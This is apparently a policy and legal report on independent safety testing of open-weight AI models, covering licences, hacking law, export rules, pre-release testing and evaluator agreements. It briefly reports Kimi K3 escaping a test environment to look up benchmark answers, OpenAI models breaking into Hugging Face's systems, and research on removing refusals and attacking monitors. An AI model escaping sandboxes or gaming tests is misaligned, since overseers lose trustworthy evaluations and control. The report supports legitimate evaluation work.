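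The non-profit's third contract is with Moonshot itself. The company has different terms for different users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 12 November, cover people in mainland China, while users elsewhere have to accept the terms on the kimi.ai website. The American non-profit would need to read those, but the mainland terms show how much a consumer service can restrict testing:

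- Users may not carry out "jailbreak attacks" or test the service's system for weaknesses without permission.
- They may not use scripts for automated or bulk use, which would rule out the hundreds of repeated attempts in a typical evaluation.
- They may not enter information that needs an export licence.
- Moonshot may use what they type to improve its models unless they contact the company to opt out, so private test questions could end up in training.
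- Moonshot may suspend or close an account without notice if the user breaks the rules.

The first rule covers most safeguard tests. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on its own copy of GLM-5.2 without breaching the model's licence, but a tester in Beijing who did the same on Kimi's consumer service would break Moonshot's terms. The non-profit would still need to test that service to find out how well Moonshot's own filters work.

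### When a use policy forbids the test

The MIT licence has no rule against asking a model for something harmful, as an evaluator does in a misuse test. The Kimi K3 licence requires users to comply with the law but doesn't list forbidden subjects. Llama 3.2's use policy has such a list, which forbids using the model to create malicious code and forbids circumventing or removing its safety measures.

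Read literally, the policy forbids much of what evaluators do. In a test like ExploitBench, the evaluator asks the model for malicious code, and an evaluator who trains away a model's refusals is removing a safety measure. The ban on malicious code applies to the act itself and has no exception for research, though an evaluator could argue that the policy is meant to prevent harm and that an exploit which never leaves a test machine harms nobody. No court seems to have decided which reading is right. An evaluator that can't take that risk would need written permission from Meta, even though the weights are public.

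If Meta ended the licence, the evaluator would have to delete its copy. Its published results would remain, but it could no longer lawfully rerun the test under that licence. An evaluator that downloads a model can therefore still lose the right to use it, even if in practice it keeps the files.

Meta has enforced its policy at least once, though not against evaluators. Chinese university researchers, some of them with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military tasks. According to GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, Meta said this broke its ban on military use and that it had taken action against the developers, but it didn't specify what action. This is weak evidence about the risk to a safety researcher, since the policy was written to prevent uses like building a military tool.

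There seems to be no public record of a developer suing an evaluator for breaking an open-weight licence. A developer would struggle to find out about a private test before the evaluator published the results. Companies that run their models as services can act much more easily. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its model reproduced scenes from films. It could do this without going to court because Southen needed an account to continue.

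### Computer-misuse law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise makes unauthorized access a crime. Neither is a serious obstacle to someone who runs a model on their own machine, because they can authorize themselves. An evaluator that rents a server has the cloud company's permission to use it as the contract allows.

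The risk returns if the test reaches someone else's computer. An agent with internet access might scan a real website or try a password on it without the owner's permission. The model's licence doesn't cover this, since Z.ai or Moonshot can't permit attacks on other people's systems. An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by disconnecting the test machine from the internet.

The law is less clear for tests on a developer's service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The ruling helps an evaluator who has a valid account but enters forbidden prompts. But the court left open whether limits in a contract can ever count as limits on access. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier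 than breaking a rule with a valid account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy offers some reassurance to people looking for security flaws, but it less clearly covers tests of whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

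### Copyright and the 2024 decision on AI research

A copyright licence for model weights depends on copyright protecting them. Developers assume that it does, but this is uncertain in the United States, where copyright requires a human author, because an automated process sets the individual numbers. No court seems to have settled the question. If copyright doesn't protect weights, Moonshot could still try to enforce its terms as a contract, but it would have to show that the user had accepted them. The uncertainty matters more to hosts that want to avoid the $20 million clause than to evaluators, who already have permission.

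In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other problems in generative AI.

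The Copyright Office acknowledged that this research was important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend an account, rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. The decision did not make AI research illegal, and researchers still have the existing exemption for good-faith security research. It did not settle whether a jailbreak can ever count as breaking a digital lock.

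An evaluator with downloaded weights can mostly ignore section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because the files have no password or encryption to break. A developer might argue that trained-in refusals are an access control, but this looks weak because a refusal limits what the model writes, and the evaluator already has access to every file. No court appears to have ruled on the argument.

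### Dangerous material produced in a test

A licence to use a model doesn't make every output legal. American law generally allows people to possess dangerous information, but it is a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it for a violent crime or knowing that they plan to. An evaluator who stores a model's answers to biology questions has no such intent. Sharing those answers needs more care, because showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague can count as an export that requires a licence, even if both people are in the United States.

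British law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but the evaluator should be able to show that the test had a genuine research purpose. Under the Computer Misuse Act, someone who supplies a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used in an offence can be guilty even if they never attack anything. Publishing a working exploit that a model wrote for software still in use is therefore much riskier than publishing the model's success rate.

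Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in both countries, so an evaluator needs the state's permission to test a model by generating them. Neither the developer's consent nor possession of the weights can replace that permission. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting designated organizations run such tests.

The licences leave these risks with the evaluator. The Kimi K3 licence provides the model and its outputs "as is" and excludes Moonshot's liability for any damage.

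### Publishing an unfavourable report

A developer that dislikes a report could sue for defamation, which covers harm to its reputation, or for trade libel, which covers false statements about its product. In the United States, a company suing for trade libel generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the statement cost it money. In England, a business suing for defamation has to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss.

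*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how much protection the law can give testers who publish an inaccurate description. *Consumer Reports* magazine wrote that the sound of individual instruments from a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". The engineer who had tested it later testified that the sound moved along the wall. Bose sued and won at trial but lost on appeal. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court that Bose had to prove the magazine knew the description was false or had serious doubts about it.

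Accuracy is still the best protection, but it is harder to achieve in hosted tests. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-4.6 scored far lower on some hosts than on others. An evaluator who published one of the low scores as the model's ability would be making a false statement about Z.ai's product, though Z.ai probably couldn't win in an American court over an honest mistake. Naming the host, the numerical precision and the settings makes the claim narrower and easier to defend.

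A company can also sue over how a critic obtained data. X, the social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breach of contract after the group collected posts from its platform and published critical research. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, so a small group takes a risk when it breaks a service's terms. Testing downloaded weights under the MIT licence gives the developer much less to sue over.

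Government evaluators face less risk of being sued for defamation. The law that lets people sue the US government for harm excludes claims for libel and slander, so DeepSeek couldn't use it to seek damages over CAISI's reports. METR and other private groups don't have this immunity.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To stop people from passing off misuse as research, independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, or companies could let suspended users appeal.

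Some companies had made similar promises about conventional security research, such as finding a flaw in a website. The proposal would have extended this protection to research on a model's behaviour. Longpre and others repeated the request in 2025 and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. But companies still decide whether to offer this protection. In 2026, Adan and colleagues still described researchers who probe models as at risk of legal threats or loss of access.

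Evaluators who can run an open-weight model themselves don't need a promise that the developer won't suspend their accounts, because they don't need an account. They also mostly don't need a promise not to sue when the licence is as broad as MIT's. That promise would still help if they tested Llama 3.2, which has a use policy, if they tested a developer's own filters, or if they couldn't afford the servers and had to use a hosted service. No company's promise can protect them from criminal law or from lawsuits by other people.

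### American restrictions on dealing with Chinese developers

In July 2026, US officials were debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnected. The options included sanctions on a developer and the Commerce Department's ICTS rule, which lets the department block technology transactions with companies linked to foreign adversaries. Both powers already existed in law, but their use against open-weight models was only under discussion. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go further and ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics warned that the ban could cover downloads.

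Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that the courts might not let the government ban a simple download of model weights, because it could count as an exempt transfer of "information". The main American sanctions law doesn't let the president restrict the import of information or informational materials. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on this exemption when they temporarily blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption also protects model weights, since they run as software and people don't read or watch them as they would a book or a video.

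The three ways of testing Kimi K3 would carry different risks under such restrictions. The government would have its weakest case against a non-profit that downloaded the weights for free. It would have a stronger case against an American host, because Moonshot's licence now requires large hosts to sign a contract, which Interconnected points out is much easier to treat as a transaction. Paying Moonshot directly for its service would most clearly count as doing business with the company.

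Sanctions could also make a testing agreement harder to get than the model. If the US government put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, an American evaluator would probably need a licence to accept special access or technical help from the company. The evaluator might still be able to test the weights it already had.

Export rules already create a milder version of this problem. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies and individuals can send to it. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to download GLM-5.2, and CAISI tested the model the following year. But an American evaluator might need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished technical findings. Export controls don't generally cover published information, so publishing a report could be legally easier than discussing it privately with Z.ai first.

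### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on some AI tools for hacking. The Indian Express reports that the draft, which was open for public comment at the time, would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. Its stated aim is to stop people from using such tools against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems.

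The draft could affect evaluators in China most directly. A Chinese group that built software for testing a model's hacking skills might need permission to share it with AISI or another foreign partner, even if they only wanted to compare results. Publishing a score is less likely to count as exporting a tool, but that would depend on the final wording.

If China's proposed export rules end up covering the publication of weights, a Chinese developer might need government approval before releasing a model, and foreign evaluators could not download it until then. A general-purpose model that is good at finding vulnerabilities could fall under a broad definition of a vulnerability-discovery tool. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal and still released the weights in November, but it reduced the model's hacking ability first.

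## What a test before release can change

Moonshot could reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because it measured that ability while it alone had the weights. Once a developer publishes weights, it can't recall or correct copies people have downloaded. This is the main reason to ask developers for a test before release, even though anyone can test the model afterwards.

### Early and late findings

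A company that runs a closed model can respond to a problem by adding a filter, banning an account or withdrawing the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. The developer also can't shut down systems that others build with the weights, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes, and the same is true if someone leaks them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

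If a test finds a problem before release, the developer can retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards, or delay or cancel the release of its weights. After release, software companies can fix the flaws that the model is good at exploiting, hosts can add filters, and the developer can improve its next model, but people who already have the files can still misuse them.

A warning after release helps more when the people in danger are the model's own users. Some users of the Qwen model that occasionally tried to contact an Alibaba server would want to know about it, and they could disconnect the model from the internet or choose another. But a criminal who learns that a model writes good exploits may start using it for that reason. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for dangers that come from deliberate misuse.

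### An illustrative calculation

A small model shows when an early test is worth its cost. All the numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let

- q be the chance that the model is dangerous,
- d the chance that an early test detects the danger,
- H the harm the model would do if nobody found the danger,
- a and b the shares of that harm that an early and a late finding avert,
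- c the cost of the delay,
- f the chance that the test raises a false alarm about a safe model, and
- D the cost of wrongly withholding a safe model.

Suppose evaluators will test the model after release in any case, and would then find anything that the early test finds. The early test only makes a difference if the model is dangerous and the test detects this, which has a probability of q·d. The share of the harm averted then rises from b to a, a gain of (a − b)·H. The developer pays for the delay whatever the result. If the model is safe, which has a probability of 1 − q, there is also a chance f of losing D. Asking first pays when

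q·d·(a − b)·H > c + (1 − q)·f·D.

With q = 0.05, d = 0.8, a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and H = 1000, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1000 = 28. If c = 5, f = 0.1 and D = 100, the right side is 5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. The left side is larger, so the test is worthwhile even though the model is probably safe.

The result is sensitive to D. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Someone who thinks this benefit is very large will worry more about false alarms. If the other numbers stay the same, asking first is no longer worthwhile once D exceeds about 242.

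The formula also assumes that the developer acts on what the test finds. If it publishes the weights regardless, defenders only get a slightly earlier warning, so a falls almost to b and the left side almost to zero. Let r be the chance that the developer acts. The benefit and the loss from false alarms are both multiplied by r, but the loss from the delay is not, because the delay happens either way. With the numbers above, r has to be at least 0.27 for the test to be worthwhile. A developer's agreement to a test is therefore not enough if it has already decided to publish.

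| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14.5 |
| The early test detects half as much (d = 0.4) | 14 | 14.5 |
| Late warnings work well (b = 0.7) | 8 | 14.5 |
| The developer acts a quarter of the time (r = 0.25) | 7 | 7.4 |
| The developer never acts (r = 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway | 2.8 | 14.5 |

### When similar weights are already public

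The last row of the table is the marginal-risk objection. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. H should therefore include only the harm this release would add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning and considers the added risk minimal when a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

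Most open-weight models are not the best in their class, and a long delay for each would do more harm than it prevented. This is a good objection to testing every release equally thoroughly. But someone has to test a model to know that it adds little, so the objection doesn't justify skipping the comparison with existing models.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones, so a developer can nearly always name a more capable closed model. But the public can only use that model with its developer's filters in place. An open-weight model with the same ability and no filters can add a lot of risk, so other open-weight models are the better baseline for misuse.

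Even with that baseline, small additions can accumulate. Each developer compares its model with the latest rival, and the new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next release. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. Comparing each release with a fixed reference point, such as the best open-weight model of a year earlier, would show the total increase since then.

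A comparison on release day can also go out of date as users train the model further, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance which conditions will trigger a new evaluation. Evaluators don't need the developer's agreement for those later tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows what a developer and outside reviewers can do before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker can train away an open-weight model's refusals. They therefore object to estimating a model's risks by measuring how often it refuses harmful requests, as developers had often done. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

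They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further in each of the two fields. OpenAI did not release these versions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, its own threshold for serious risk. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that threshold. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit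 that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what was already public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the answer changed during testing, when Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. Until then, OpenAI had compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. On most of the biology tests, some open-weight model now scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. That makes their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk more convincing. They report that the results contributed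 to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### What METR's review added

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method as outside reviewers. They received unpublished details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and could question its authors for an hour. METR says it also received transcripts from tests of o4-mini, which OpenAI had already retrained in the same way. The reviewers could therefore suggest changes before OpenAI finished its work on gpt-oss.

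OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, marked six of those as highly urgent, and reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's own table lists eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

Some of the changes were important. In three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 had already beaten the human experts. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so a high score there could have decided whether a model counted as High. METR asked for more checks on this test. An earlier version overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA at METR's request. In the illustrative model, correcting the test made a false alarm less likely, and the closer training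 material made the test more likely to detect a real danger.

OpenAI kept the review narrow, accepting only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse.

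METR also could not check how OpenAI turned its measurements into a decision. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR's work therefore gives readers more confidence in OpenAI's test scores, but not much more in its thresholds.

OpenAI lists changes to its tests and reports, but none to the released model. The review may still have had an effect, since a better test could have given a more worrying result. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, but it couldn't have done it without some arrangement. Outsiders can now repeat the dangerous training, but too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

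### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its software (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

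UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. They used ExploitBench, which tests exploits against Chrome's JavaScript software, and the simulated attack on a corporate network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
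| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The institutes don't explain why Moonshot's hosting limited them to selected tests. One likely reason is that Moonshot's servers would have received any private test questions. AISI had planned to run its full comparison on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The institutes based their overall score for the model's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the score had a larger margin of error than other models' scores.

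A single benchmark can also miss an ability altogether. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in ExploitBench, which tests exploits for Chrome's JavaScript software. Yet Moonshot later reported that it solved 33.3% of the tasks in an internal test that requires this, mostly against other kinds of software. The internal test may be easier, and outsiders can't check it. But the failure on ExploitBench was clearly not strong evidence that Kimi K3 couldn't write a complete exploit for anything.

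The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the weak results. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, the training data would have contained few examples of hacking. This is speculation, but it shows why testing a model only through its service can be misleading. Anyone with the weights could train the model on the missing material.

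There is no evidence that Moonshot took part. The joint assessment doesn't mention any help from the company, and Moonshot's launch announcement doesn't mention an outside safety test.

The assessment also had no visible effect on the release, but this is weak evidence of how Moonshot would have responded to a worse result. The institutes had found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than models already available, which gave Moonshot little reason to withhold it. If they had found a serious problem, Moonshot would have had four days before its own deadline, which is enough time to postpone a release but probably not to retrain and retest a model of this size.

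Some evidence came only after the weights were public. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security company Irregular tested its own copy of the model on real targets. In August, Kimi K3 attracted attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's launch announcement had warned that the model could be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for the user. A longer test before release might have shown the extent of this behavior.

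### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, as promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This time, the company described a safety measure it had taken before release.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in two stages of the training. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept general programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that material left in.

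The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released model.

Whether this is a large reduction depends on the comparison. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the version without the cuts had gained 57.2 percentage points in about three months, and removing the data erased only a sixth of that gain. Maier rightly points out that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download.

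OpenAI also had limited success with filtering. It roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities that was trained without that reduction. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Moonshot tried to remove the security data and OpenAI only reduced some of the biology data. But both suggest that a developer who finds a dangerous ability before release may not be able to remove much of it by filtering data. In the illustrative model, *a* would then be well below 0.9 unless the developer was also willing to withhold the weights.

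Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it considers Kimi K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot is judging marginal risk against closed models, so by this reasoning it could release a model much better than any that attackers could already download.

Comparisons with other open-weight models give mixed support for the cuts. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the internal test. The cuts therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from about five points above that model to about five points below it, which is a better argument for them than the 9.5-point drop alone. But IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists a score of only 57.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same test. It also lists Moonshot's ExploitBench results, which are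 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, with no figure for DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot's customers could run public tests through the service before the weights came out, so Maier was partly wrong to write in October that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until then. Maier also overestimated how much outsiders could check with the weights, since Moonshot hasn't published the internal test or the version of the model without the cuts.

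| What an outsider might check | Before the weights were public | After the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| 81.0% for the released model on the internal test | No | No |
| 90.5% for the version without the cuts | No | No |
| Scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark | Yes, through Moonshot's service and any filters on it | Yes, on their own copy |
| Whether further training restores the lost ability | No | Yes |

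The last question is probably the most important for misuse. Someone who wants a better hacking model could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot removed. Moonshot's comparison shows how much ability the model lost when that material was removed, but not how easily an attacker could restore it. OpenAI trained a worst-case version of gpt-oss before release to answer that sort of question. An evaluator could have asked Moonshot for a similar test, but could not have run one through a chat service.

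### How far staged release can replace an agreement

During a staged release like Moonshot's two launches, an evaluator can choose what to test without asking the developer and publish a warning in time for the developer to postpone releasing the weights. Several groups can test at once without adding to the delay the developer already planned. For abilities measurable by sending prompts, such testing may provide much of what an agreement would.

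But only six full working days passed between the launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights, and only seven for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both periods are well short of the 20 days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, though so were the two weeks METR had under its agreement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Outsiders also can't use the service to find out what the model could do after further training, unless the developer offers that training to customers. Filters on the service may hide abilities that anyone can use once the weights are released. Suppose these limits halve the chance of detecting a danger, to d = 0.4, and the developer acts on half of all warnings. With the other numbers from the example, testing through the service has a net value of 2.25, with no delay to subtract. A fuller test under an agreement has a net value of 4.25 after subtracting the loss from delay. Staged release provides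 about half of that benefit in this example, but it would provide none if the danger appeared only after further training.

The chance that the developer acts is harder to estimate. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot changed the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so both companies are willing to act on a danger before release. But Moonshot acted on its own measurements, and neither case shows how a developer would respond to an outsider whose tests it had not agreed to. A public warning could pressure the company, or the company could dismiss it as the work of a foreign government or a rival.

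Moonshot also announced the release date for both models in advance. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* recommends the stricter practice of publishing the weights only after a long enough period without serious problems and once the developer is sufficiently confident that it can manage the risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tying each release to specific, testable safety criteria. A developer could adopt such a rule without signing anything with an evaluator. It would have to publish the criteria at launch, give outsiders a few weeks to test the model, and postpone releasing the weights if the model failed.

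## Agreements, legal duties and the objections to them

A developer that publishes its safety criteria and gives outsiders time to test is cooperating with them without a contract. Other arrangements range from answering an email about settings to giving evaluators desks in the company's office. Developers that give more access usually want more say over what the evaluator publishes, although some agreements from late 2026 limit this.

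### Forms of cooperation

| Form | What the developer gives | What the developer can control |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of results | Comments on a draft | Nothing, unless the evaluator agrees to wait for approval |
| Technical answers | Settings, formats and facts about training | Which questions it answers, and how fully |
| Early access | The model before release, through a service or as files | The version, the time allowed and often publication |
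| Review of the developer's own tests | Methods, data and results | Which documents the reviewer sees and which recommendations it will consider |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and staff | The subjects covered, the length of the stay and some redactions |

An evaluator can give a developer advance notice and invite comments on a draft without giving it a right to approve what is published. Deeper access can come with redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

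The developer of an open-weight model could give an evaluator early access by sending it the weights. The evaluator could then train the model further and keep its test questions private, while the developer still had time to change its plans. The developer would have to trust the evaluator not to leak the weights, but a leak would harm it less than it would harm a company that never meant to publish them.

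A review is less work for the evaluator, but the evaluator has to rely on the company's own experiments. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review of gpt-oss because few outsiders have the infrastructure for dangerous training on that scale.

Embedded evaluation is the newest form. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but they could not query the model involved.

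### Who decides what the evaluator publishes

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. One lets the evaluator publish research for non-commercial purposes, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. It also makes every output of a "non-public model" confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date.

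Under this definition, a model version stops being non-public once OpenAI publishes its weights, but earlier checkpoints and special versions without refusals stay confidential. Another extract exempts research results from confidentiality if they come from a version the public can use. An evaluator whose agreement includes that clause could repeat its tests on the downloaded weights and publish the new results. If the agreement included only the first extract, OpenAI might argue that the evaluator still needed its approval to publish them.

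METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR reports that the approval process didn't change its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

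The edit was short, but it concerned the recommendation on OpenAI's criteria for "High" capability, the only urgent recommendation that METR judged OpenAI had not fully carried out. Readers would have learned something from how OpenAI's account had changed. Because of METR's footnote about the edit, they at least know that something is missing.

Anthropic gave METR much better terms in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally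 try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. So far only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

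OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against the company. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is examining the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

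OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical post by the blogger thezvi, which objects that the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

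| | METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Draft paper, description of the training data, transcripts | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Developer's approval to publish | Required | Not required | Required for employees' statements that Apollo can't establish independently |
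| Redactions | Anything OpenAI considered confidential | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |
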